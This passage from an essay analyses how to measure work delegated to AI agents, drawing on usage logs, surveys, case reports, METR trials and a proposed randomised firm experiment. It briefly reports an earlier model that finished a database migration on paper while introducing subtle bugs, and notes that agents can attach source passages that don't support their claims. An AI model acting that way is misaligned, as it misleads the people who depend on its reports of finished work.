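Even the 20-minute figure depends on people's guesses about how long they would otherwise have spent. Recipients may be wrong about whether AI produced a document, and someone who dislikes a report may be quicker to blame AI for it. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it may benefit if they believe they have an expensive problem with how their staff work.

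The survey also doesn't measure how much time senders saved. Work of this kind lowers overall productivity only if recipients lose more time than senders save, so the survey can't show whether AI is dragging down productivity, as Fortune (2025) suggested it might be. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people receive such work and resent it, but weak evidence of how much time they lose to it. A firm can get a better figure by asking everyone who uses a deliverable, not just the person who requested it, to log the minutes they spend checking and fixing it.

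### Why cheap checking can matter more than a high success rate

To reconcile a ledger, a bookkeeper matches each entry with the bank statement and tries to explain every difference. This can take a day, but a reviewer can compare the final balances and look through the unexplained items in half an hour. This check misses some errors, such as a payment in the wrong expense category, but a missing or duplicated payment usually leaves a visible difference.

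No single figure shows whether a legal opinion is right. A reviewer can quickly confirm that each case it cites exists, but has to redo much of the research to find out whether it missed a case that supports the opposite conclusion.

These illustrative figures assume that a person redoes any rejected work in full and that review catches every serious fault:

| | Reconciled ledger | Legal opinion |
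|---|---|---|
| Person's cost | $400 | $3,000 |
| Agent and extra briefing | $20 | $50 |
| Review | $25 | $2,400 |
| Break-even acceptance rate | 11% | 82% |
| Assumed acceptance rate | 50% | 80% |
| Average result | Saves $155 | Loses $50 |

The firm should delegate only the ledgers, even though the agent is much better at opinions. If the agent became perfect at opinions but the lawyers still checked each one as carefully, the firm would save $550 per opinion. If the agent stayed at 80% but the lawyers could check its work in half the time, the firm would save $1,150. In this example, a developer that wanted to sell to law firms should focus on making the opinions easier to check rather than making them perfect.

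An agent's work could be quicker to check if the agent attached the exact passage behind each claim and listed its searches, including those that found nothing. For a financial memo, a sheet linking every figure to a page in the accounts would also help. This adds to the computing bill, but an extra $20 is worth paying if it saves a lawyer an hour. The reviewer still has to check that the passages support the claims, because an agent can attach one that doesn't.

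Better briefing can also pay for itself. On a $600 project, spending an extra $30 on briefing is worthwhile if it raises the acceptance rate by more than five percentage points or saves more than $30 of review.

The investment team's sample shows how much difference all this can make. Its agent's acceptable work corresponded to 492 hours a quarter, before any checking. Suppose briefing and review take half an hour for a spreadsheet update, two hours for a company profile and six hours for a due-diligence memo:

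| Kind of work | Hours by hand | Acceptance rate | Break-even hours for briefing and review | Assumed hours | Saved per deliverable | Saved per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet updates | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 182 |
| Company profiles | 8 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| Due-diligence memos | 40 | 10% | 4 | 6 | −2 | −30 |

If the team delegates everything, briefing and review take up 250 of the 492 hours, and the team saves 242. If it keeps the memos and delegates the rest, it saves 272 hours, or about 14% of its 2,000 hours, rather than the 25% estimated from the acceptable work alone. Six hours is already quick for checking a memo that takes a week to write. But if a better agent got two memos in ten right, the team would break even at eight hours per memo, so delegating them at six hours each would start to save time.

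## Measuring how much work people hand over

The investment team can save 272 hours a quarter only if its analysts actually give the agent their spreadsheets and company profiles, and then use what it returns. Researchers have three main ways to find out whether people do this, each with a large blind spot:

| Source | What researchers can learn from it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What people ask for, how often they step in and how long an agent works | What people do with the output afterwards, and any use of other companies' AI |
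| Worker surveys | What people say they do with AI, whichever product they use | Edits, minutes and errors that people forget or never notice |
| Employer surveys | Which firms use AI, and what managers have decided about hiring and outsourcing | How individual employees use it, especially through personal accounts |

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. To protect privacy, Anthropic has Claude label the conversations, and its researchers analyse only the totals. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) defines five types of interaction in two groups:

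| Group | Type | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Gives Claude a task, which it completes with little back-and-forth |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Has Claude do a task and gives it feedback as needed |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude |
| Augmentation | Learning | Asks for information or an explanation |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on the user's own work |

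Anthropic reports separately on Claude.ai, its chat product, and on its API, which businesses and developers use to connect their own software to Claude. It treats Claude.ai as mostly consumer use and the API as mostly business use.

| Data from | Claude.ai, automation | Claude.ai, augmentation | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not stated |
| August 2025 | about 49% | about 47% | 77% |
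| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | Not stated | 53% | Sharply lower |

The 53% comes from PPC Land, a marketing trade site that covered the March edition. The remaining few percent of conversations fit none of the five types.

Automation narrowly overtook augmentation on Claude.ai in August 2025, but augmentation was ahead again three months later. The August result had seemed to show that people were learning to hand over whole tasks. Chance can't explain the reversal, because samples of a million conversations have a margin of error of only about 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic had switched to a newer model for labelling the conversations, which may have moved the figures a little. It had also added features such as file creation and persistent memory, which may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively.

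The February fall in business automation is harder to interpret. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that automation in API traffic "decreased sharply" but augmentation rose only slightly. If both are right, much of the lost share must have gone to records that fit none of the five types. The API sample also contained more traffic from Claude Code, which splits a coding job into many small requests. Businesses may therefore have delegated as much work as before.

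### Why automation isn't the same as delegation

Anthropic's automation category is much broader than the delegation of finished work. "Translate this paragraph into French" counts as automation, although the paragraph may be a tiny part of a job. Feedback loops also count, although the user is steering. The June edition's example is a user who has Claude edit an email and then make it more casual.

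In November 2025, Claude classified only 46% of Claude.ai conversations as work, compared with 74% of API records. The 45% automation share on Claude.ai therefore includes conversations in which people had Claude do their homework or plan a holiday. Each conversation also counts once, whether the task would take a person five minutes or five days.

Anthropic can analyse API use only as isolated pairs of a request and a response. If someone sends a report back for revision ten times, the sample may contain just one of those exchanges, with little of the surrounding context for the labeller to see. This could make business use look more automated than it is. Claude also judged that it had succeeded in only 49% of API records, compared with 67% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better partly because they can clarify and correct as they go. If so, many of the tasks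 counted as automated may have failed with nobody there to correct them.

Anthropic's labour-market research also uses these labels. It measures an occupation's exposure to AI by giving full weight to tasks that people automate with Claude and half weight to tasks where they collaborate with it. A job made up of two equally long tasks, one of each kind, has an exposure of 75%. An automated task gets full weight even if workers throw away half of what Claude returns.

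The June edition is more relevant to delegation because it also classifies what each conversation produced. Anthropic (2026) found that documents and reports were the most common output of work conversations, at 20%, followed by explanations at 9% and email drafts at 7%. Separating explanations from reports is an improvement because people can use an explanation without delivering it to a client.

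In the same edition, the amount of back-and-forth differed greatly between products, even for similar requests. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The chat figure includes Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A single prompt that produces a finished article looks very much like delegation, but the log doesn't include later edits made elsewhere, and the writer may still have spent the afternoon rewriting the article in a word processor.

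### How long agents work before a person steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give agents, mainly using data from Claude Code. It measures how long each *turn* lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand is that long, so the 99.9th-percentile figures describe the most ambitious users rather than typical ones.

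Anthropic argues that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. One of its reasons is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a better model came out. It also contrasts their length with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though it acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. This contrast is weak evidence, because the horizon measures how long tasks take humans. Agents work faster, so short turns may still use all of a model's ability. Short turns may also be sensible because checking the work takes effort.

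By default, a Claude Code user has to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code about ten times. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every step.

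If 9% of turns are interrupted and interruptions are independent, only about 39% of ten-turn sessions (0.91¹⁰) would have none. Even those sessions aren't strictly delegation, because a person normally sends a message to start each turn. A better measure would be the share of sessions that reach a finished product after a single human message, although it wouldn't show what happened to the product afterward.

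The approval figures are also easy to misread, because they reflect how much freedom people give the agent, which can differ from how much of its work they use as finished. One programmer can let Claude act freely for an hour and then rewrite everything it produced, while another can approve 40 actions one by one and use the result unchanged.

On Claude.ai, experience seems to have a different effect. The March edition found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give Claude a task and leave it to finish, and more likely to work through the task with it. So we can't assume people delegate more as they get used to AI. This finding doesn't contradict the Claude Code results, because the products, users and measures all differ.

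### Tokens and hours at OpenAI

OpenAI has done comparable research on Codex, which began as a coding agent and now also does office work. OpenAI estimates how long a person would take to do the jobs that users request. By May 2026, 80.6% of users had requested at least one job estimated to take 30 minutes or more, and 70.2% had requested one estimated to take over an hour.

These percentages count people rather than requests, so the 80.6% includes both someone who asks for one long report and 199 small corrections and someone who delegates long reports all day. The figures show that most users have tried giving Codex a substantial job, but they don't measure how much of those users' work Codex does.

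By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users among OpenAI's employees regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, using several agents in parallel. Over an eight-hour day, that would mean seven or eight agents running at once. The employees can't have followed all of this work closely, so they probably delegated some of it almost fully. The hours may also include many failed or duplicate attempts.

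OpenAI also measures the number of tokens that its models generate. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI now generates more than 85% of their output tokens on Codex. But a large share of tokens can come from a small share of requests. If a lawyer asks a chatbot 20 questions, with answers of 500 tokens each, and gives Codex one job that generates 60,000 tokens, Codex accounts for 86% of the tokens (60,000 of 70,000) but only one of the 21 requests. Neither figure measures how much of the lawyer's own work the Codex job replaced.

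Token counts have the same weakness in comparisons between firms. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of firms by AI usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, and describes this as a proxy for depth of use. But a firm whose agents often fail and start again would also generate a lot of tokens.

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gives a more direct sign that many people now ask an agent for finished work. In June, knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, or roughly a million people, and they mainly used it to create files such as reports and spreadsheets. These figures don't measure how many of those files reach a client.

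### What happens after the log ends

Suppose three analysts each use a single prompt to ask an agent for a company profile, then download the result. The first sends it to a partner unchanged, the second spends three hours rewriting it, and the third deletes it and starts again. The three sessions look identical in the log, and Claude would probably label each one "directive".

The opposite mistake is also possible. A fourth analyst gets a profile from the agent and asks 12 questions about its sources, which makes the conversation look collaborative, but she then sends the profile on unchanged.

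Anthropic acknowledges in its study of agents that a person may review an agent's work later, outside the data Anthropic can observe. To find out whether this happened, the company would need access to the customer's documents and email, and most customers would rightly refuse.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. As a result, many have turned to building tools to help monitor the agents. Presumably they leave much of the output unread. Some of it may go straight into use and some may never be used, but the number of agent hours is the same either way.

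The agents also don't work entirely on their own. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. A company can therefore have far more agent hours than employee hours and still depend on people to steer much of the work.

### What surveys ask

Surveys can cover what happens after the log ends, but most survey questions are about use. The polling company Gallup, for example, asks US employees how often they use AI at work.

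How often people use AI is a poor guide to how much work they delegate. An employee who asks a chatbot for a synonym every morning is a daily user. A colleague who uses AI only a few times a year, but has an agent produce the whole quarterly report and uses it unchanged, hands over far more work.

Surveys have a big advantage over logs because researchers can choose a sample that represents all workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes research, funded by the think tank Equitable Growth, that uses a nationally representative survey to measure how workers are adopting generative AI. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also studied AI adoption at work and found that the reality falls short of the AI industry's claims. Representative data are the right check on such claims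 because everyone in an AI company's logs has chosen to use its product.

Respondents to Anthropic's own survey differed from the US workforce. Around 30% of the roughly 9,700 analysed in the June edition worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic asked them what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and over a third expected it to handle most of them within a year. The question concerns whole tasks, but the answers are opinions about what AI can do rather than reports of what people gave it.

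The survey's design is more promising than its sample. Anthropic linked each person's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions, using methods meant to protect their privacy. If the survey also asked what people did with the output, it could provide much of the information missing from Anthropic's logs.

A few surveys have asked about delegation directly. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers. According to a set of notes on that study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, most employees could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They were among the heaviest AI users anywhere, but the models they used are now far out of date. The most useful question was in Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, in which workers said they used only 6% of AI outputs unchanged, though an output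 could be a single paragraph.

Employer surveys are further removed from the work. They usually count firms, which can give a very different result from counting workers. Suppose one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers are at a firm that does. The large firm also counts as a user even if only one department has bought a subscription. But managers may know things their staff don't, such as whether the firm has stopped hiring freelancers for a certain kind of job. Interviews, like those at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), can help explain such decisions but can't show how common they are.

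A worker survey could get much closer to delegation by asking about one specific deliverable:

1. Think of the last document, spreadsheet or other file you finished and sent to someone at work. Who or what produced the first complete version?
2. What did you change before sending it?
3. How many minutes did you spend on it in total?
4. Has anybody had to correct it since?

People can probably remember one recent file better than they can estimate their habits over a year. Researchers would have to contact some respondents again for the last question, because it may take weeks for anyone to notice an error.

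### Four measures of delegation

A firm doesn't have to rely on memory, since it has its own files. It could track four numbers:

- The *no-human-draft share* is the share of all tasks for which an agent returned the first complete version and nobody drafted or steered it on the way.
- The *unedited share* is the share of those versions that people used exactly as returned.
- *Human minutes per accepted deliverable* is all the time that people spent on the delegated tasks, including failures, divided by the number of acceptable deliverables the firm ended up with.
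- The *reversal share* is the share of the agent's deliverables in use that somebody later had to withdraw, redo or correct.

Suppose a team of five people finishes 100 tasks in a month. Each task would take about 150 minutes by hand. For every task given to the agent, someone spends 10 minutes writing the brief and 20 minutes reviewing the result.

| What happened | Tasks | Human minutes each | Total minutes |
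|---|---|---|---|
| A person did the work without AI | 40 | 150 | 6,000 |
| A person did the work with some help from AI | 25 | 120 | 3,000 |
| The agent did the work and the team used it unedited | 18 | 30 | 540 |
| The agent did the work and a person edited it | 9 | 70 | 630 |
| The agent did the work, but a person rejected it and started again | 8 | 180 | 1,440 |

The agent produced the first complete version of 35 deliverables, and the team used 27 of them, with or without edits. Over the next three months, the team found serious mistakes in three of the 27 and had to replace those three.

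| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No-human-draft share | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| Unedited share | 18 / 35 | 51% |
| Human minutes per accepted deliverable | (540 + 630 + 1,440) / 35 | 75 minutes |
| Reversal share | 3 / 27 | 11% |

Delegation roughly halves the human time per task, from 150 minutes to 75. If the team had counted only the 18 unedited successes, it would have reported 30 minutes and thought the agent made it five times as fast. If each of the three replacements takes another 150 minutes, the actual human time per task rises to about 87 minutes.

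More familiar measures would give a very different impression of this team. If all five people use AI every day, a survey would report 100% daily use. AI played some part in 60 of the 100 tasks, and if each of those took one conversation, a log analysis might classify 35 of the 60 conversations (58%) as automation. But if two of the three reversals were among the unedited deliverables, the team used an agent's work without having to edit or replace it in only 16 of the 100 tasks. All of these figures are correct, but only the last one measures delegation that worked from start to finish.

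Most of the data is easy to collect. The firm can save each file the agent returns and automatically compare it with the version the firm sends out. It should decide beforehand what counts as an edit, since changing a font isn't the same as changing a debt figure. The minutes are harder to collect because people dislike filling in timesheets, but if the team does many tasks, recording the minutes for a random tenth of them would be enough for a rough estimate.

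The firm should also track the same kinds of reversals in work done by people, because without that comparison it can't tell whether 11% is high. One month of data is also too little for a precise estimate, since three reversals out of 27 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 29%.

Any of these numbers can mislead if managers reward it on its own. A team can raise its unedited share by not reading what the agent sends. The reversal share would then probably rise, but only after a delay and only if somebody notices the mistakes. A firm could catch more mistakes by having an expert recheck a few randomly chosen unedited deliverables every month.

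## Comparing case reports with controlled productivity studies

We could calculate that the team of five in the last example halved its time per task only because we assumed that each task would take 150 minutes by hand. A real firm doesn't know that figure, but it can ask someone to estimate it, or it can time people doing some of the tasks without AI.

Case reports, in which a company or an individual describes what happened when they gave AI a job, often describe enormous savings, but they nearly always rely on an estimate of what the job would have taken without AI. Controlled studies measure the work both with and without AI, and they find much smaller savings.

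### Stripe's one-day migration

The most striking case comes from Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5. In an early trial, the payments company Stripe used the model for a migration (moving existing software to a new language, library or way of doing things) in a 50-million-line Ruby codebase. Fable 5 finished in a day what would otherwise have taken "a whole team over two months by hand".

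Stripe reported this result, and Anthropic chose to publish it. Nobody did the migration by hand, so the two-month figure for doing it that way is an estimate. The announcement doesn't give the team size assumed in that estimate, how long people spent preparing and reviewing the work, or whether bugs turned up later. Migration by hand may also be the wrong comparison, because engineers often write scripts to make repetitive changes across a large codebase.

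The saving could still be very large. Suppose the job would have taken five people 43 days each, or 215 person-days. If Stripe's engineers spent 50 person-days on preparation, review and repairs, they would still have saved about 77% of the labour. The report is decent evidence that the model can do a huge job of this kind, but a poor guide to the exact saving.

Migrations also suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can often run the same tests on both. A due-diligence memo, by contrast, has no earlier version to check it against.

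Some other migrations have results that are easier to check. In an account of its own projects, Anthropic describes an engineer who moved an internal tool off its Python toolchain, using 27 million tokens for the main part of the job. The tool's build time fell from about eight minutes per platform to about two seconds. Anyone at the company can confirm this by timing a build, but it measures how good the new program is, not how much labour the agent saved.

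The outcome in a case report can also depend on when the report is written. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* features Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. An earlier Claude Opus model had technically finished a database migration for Cognition but introduced a series of subtle bugs. A report written on the day the model finished would have described the migration as a success.

### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

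*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) contains a more independent set of cases. Ethan Mollick is a professor at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. No AI company funds him, according to *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), though he used Fable 5.2 before its public launch. He chose the tasks himself and made them varied and hard.

In one trial, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked on the first try. Mollick had delegated the whole task, and he could check the result by playing the games.

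In another case, Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and picked a service that tells equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects before bidding opens. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the service's first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of his MBA students.

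However, he stopped before launching the business, so he judged a plan and not a company with customers. He suspects a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt. If that means three hours, the total is about 13 hours a month, or 39 times the limit he had set.

The third example is a website that recreates a demanding literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. Mollick thinks it would have taken people months. He checked it himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. But the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also explained the poems' rhythm and word choice without reference to what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He gave so much direction that the process was closer to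 revising a series of drafts than to delegating the work.

*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, covers two more trials. On a first reading, Mollick found that the model's research paper on entrepreneurship exceeded what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. He also had Fable 5.2 lead a group of agents that built 328 3D worlds in two days. When he told them to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones, the agents wrote about 87,000 words of rules for themselves.

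Mollick is well qualified to judge a business plan or a paper in his own field, and he published the failures along with the successes, so these trials are better evidence than most vendors' stories. But he knew that an AI had done the work. No person attempted the same tasks, so "months of human work" is an estimate, just as Stripe's two months is.

### Interviews at 58 companies

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, trucking companies and hedge funds. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's researchers chose the companies for their range rather than to represent the economy.

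Two-thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules.

A decision like that is better evidence than an opinion about productivity, because the company will have too few reviewers if it is wrong. But the decision doesn't show that the company was right. Neely calls the study "a signal rather than a census", because a vendor was interviewing its own customers. The interviews would not include companies that had tried Claude and given up on it.

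The interviews also revealed problems that a success story would probably leave out. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a chief investment officer who discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. Staff elsewhere complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents much like the workslop in BetterUp's survey. A large law firm's operations director planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out what it would cost.

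*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) is a study of more than twenty companies for an MIT working group, so it avoids the problem of a vendor interviewing its own customers. But its aim was to find patterns in how companies experiment with AI and how jobs change, not to time the same work with and without AI.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known controlled trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

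If a task would take 100 minutes without AI but takes 119 minutes with it, a developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes, an overestimate of nearly 50%.

The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, because the developers knew their own code very well and the tools were far weaker than today's agents. The misjudgement matters more, since most case reports depend on this kind of guess.

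METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

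The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include zero effect. METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

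Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so the average saving is 27.5%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup. I think that's likely, but it assumes developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and in 2025 they were wrong about whether it helped them at all. They might still rank their tasks correctly even if they overestimate the time saved on every task.

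Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long each task took. Several used AI to write more tests or documentation, so they weren't producing the same thing under both conditions.

### Trials and comparisons inside companies

The largest randomised trial in office work tested an AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025) reports on the trial, which included 7,137 workers at 66 firms. A randomly selected group got access to Copilot in the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing, and about 80% of them used it. In the second half of the six-month trial, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in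 the number or mix of tasks that people did.

Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, a useful but modest saving. Microsoft sells the product and employs several of the researchers, but workers were randomly assigned, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The trial's main limitation here is that it tested an assistant for reading email, which is very different from an agent that returns a finished report.

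Most 2026 research on agents compares groups that were not randomly assigned. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that use the same software to track engineering work. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how firms changed after adopting AI with how other firms changed over the same period. Agents made coding more productive, but firms' software output rose by less. Reviews of agent-era code took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update that covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and runs to August 2026.

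Firms choose when to adopt agents, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. For example, a firm might buy agents just as it starts an ambitious project, which would slow reviews even without the agents.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, shows why a comparison group is still worth having. The study followed 669 developers whose projects began using agents and 228 whose projects didn't. Code reviews became quicker, less detailed and more lenient in both groups. Without the second group, this change could have been mistaken for carelessness caused by AI. The main change Awan links to agents is that descriptions of code changes became 76.8% longer, which may not mean much because agents can write those too. Testing improved slightly, and coding effort stayed about the same.

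These reviews became quicker, but Chen and Stratton found that agents made reviews slower. The two studies cover different developers and measure review differently, so they could both be right. It would be unwise to assume that every team will have the same bottleneck.

Wilmers and colleagues found that individual Anthropic employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Following the same people rules out differences in talent as an explanation, but not other changes over time. Employees were gaining experience, and the company was growing extremely fast, which could have made sales easier to close.

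### Why case reports and trials disagree

The gap between case reports and controlled studies is partly due to their studying different things. Stripe gave a whole migration to a model from 2026. In METR's first trial, developers used tools from early 2025 and stayed in charge of every task. The office trial tested an even older assistant. Scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that models have improved a great deal since then, and a careful trial can easily take a year to run and publish.

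Older evidence also remains in use. Cohere's *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap* notes that the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament have cited a 2023 estimate that 80% of US workers have tasks exposed to language models. That estimate describes which tasks AI might affect, so it can't show how much time anyone saves.

There is much less evidence that handing over the whole task is better than working with an assistant. None of these trials randomly assigned people to one or the other. OpenAI estimates that delegating to GPT-5 saved only about 11% of an expert's time, after counting the time spent reviewing its output and redoing work where needed.

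Misjudged time savings have the best experimental support, which comes from METR's first trial. But a company can also underestimate the savings. 虎嗅网 describes an executive whose staff wouldn't tell him how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. His estimate would have been too low.

Selective reporting certainly affects the case reports, though nobody knows by how much. Suppose an agent cuts the work by 90% on one project in 50 and saves nothing on the others. If 500 customers each try it on one project, about ten of them will see the 90% saving. A vendor can truthfully publish the best of these results, even though the average saving across all 500 is 1.8%. Failures may be reported selectively too. Cognition's failed migration appeared in an article promoting the model that replaced the one that failed.

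People also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that employees estimated this was true of 27% of the work Claude helped with. Faisal reports that in the company interviews, about half of the uses that increased output improved products and services or created new ones. Both figures are substantial, though they depend on people's own accounts.

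This work can be valuable, but counting the hours a person would have needed to do it exaggerates its value. Suppose an agent builds a dashboard with one hour of an analyst's help, and the analyst would have needed 40 hours to build it alone. If the firm would never have spent more than three hours on a dashboard, the agent has created at most two hours' worth of value, not 39.

Slow reorganisation would explain why savings on individual tasks don't always show up in a firm's results. Chen and Stratton's review bottleneck is the best evidence. The office trial fits too, because workers could cut their email time on their own but couldn't redesign their jobs. In the company interviews, the most valuable uses of AI involved reorganising work, for example by letting one person run a whole process or moving staff to the steps that agents can't do. The companies may have been right that reorganising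 created the value, but they might also have reorganised most thoroughly where AI was already working well.

### An experiment with whole tasks

A firm could test delegation directly by assigning its tasks at random to three groups:

| Group | What happens | Human time to count |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | An employee does the task without AI | Doing the work, review and corrections |
| Human with AI | An employee does the task and uses AI in any way they like | The same, including time spent prompting and checking |
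| AI only | An agent works from the brief and nobody steers it; the usual manager accepts or rejects the result, and an employee redoes rejected tasks | Any extra briefing, review and redoing |

Comparing the last two groups would show whether delegation beats assistance with the same model, which none of the studies above can do.

To avoid METR's selection problem, the firm should decide before the trial which kinds of work to include, then enter every such task that arrives rather than let employees choose. For each task, the manager writes the brief and estimates how long the work will take, and then a computer assigns the task to a group. A manager who already knew the assignment might write a better brief for the agent than for a colleague.

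A task must stay in its original group whatever happens to it. If the agent fails and an employee spends four hours doing the work, those hours count toward the AI-only group. If an employee refuses to do a task without AI, someone else does it by hand and the firm records the refusal. METR suggests that shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could make people more willing to comply. In this design, AI is forbidden for only a third of the tasks and nobody has to avoid it for more than a few weeks, which would probably also help.

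Employees who run several agents at once can't easily tell how much time they spent on each task. The firm can record the whole working day, with their permission, and divide the time between tasks based on which files and programs they had open. This is better than limiting them to one trial task at a time, which would remove an advantage of using agents.

Two people then grade every final deliverable without knowing which group it came from. They should also grade the agent's original version of any task an employee redid, so the firm can see whether the manager rejected good work. For the next six months, the firm logs every error anyone finds and how long it takes to fix.

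### How many tasks it would take

Times for different tasks vary enormously, so researchers usually analyse their logarithms. For a comparison between two groups, the number of tasks needed in each is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / (ln 0.8)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The ln 0.8 represents that effect, a 20% time saving. σ is the standard deviation of the log times after adjusting for each task's expected duration.

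METR's first trial gives a realistic value for σ. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, which implies a standard error of (ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) / 3.92, or about 0.079. If the 246 tasks were split evenly, σ is 0.079 / √(2/123), or about 0.62. With that value, the formula gives about 121 tasks per group to detect a 20% change, so METR's trial was about the right size.

Comparing logarithms of task time can mislead in the AI-only group, though. Suppose every task takes a person 120 minutes, briefing and reviewing the agent takes 30 minutes, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time. A success then takes 30 minutes of human time, and a failure takes 150 because a person has to do the task anyway. The average is 126 minutes, but an analysis of logarithms compares geometric means, and the geometric mean is only about 109 minutes. The firm would conclude that it was saving 9% of staff time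 when it was actually using 5% more.

The main result should therefore be the average number of minutes. If human-only tasks average 120 minutes with a standard deviation of 72, and AI-only tasks average 96 with a standard deviation of 84, the required number is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²(72² + 84²) / (120 − 96)²

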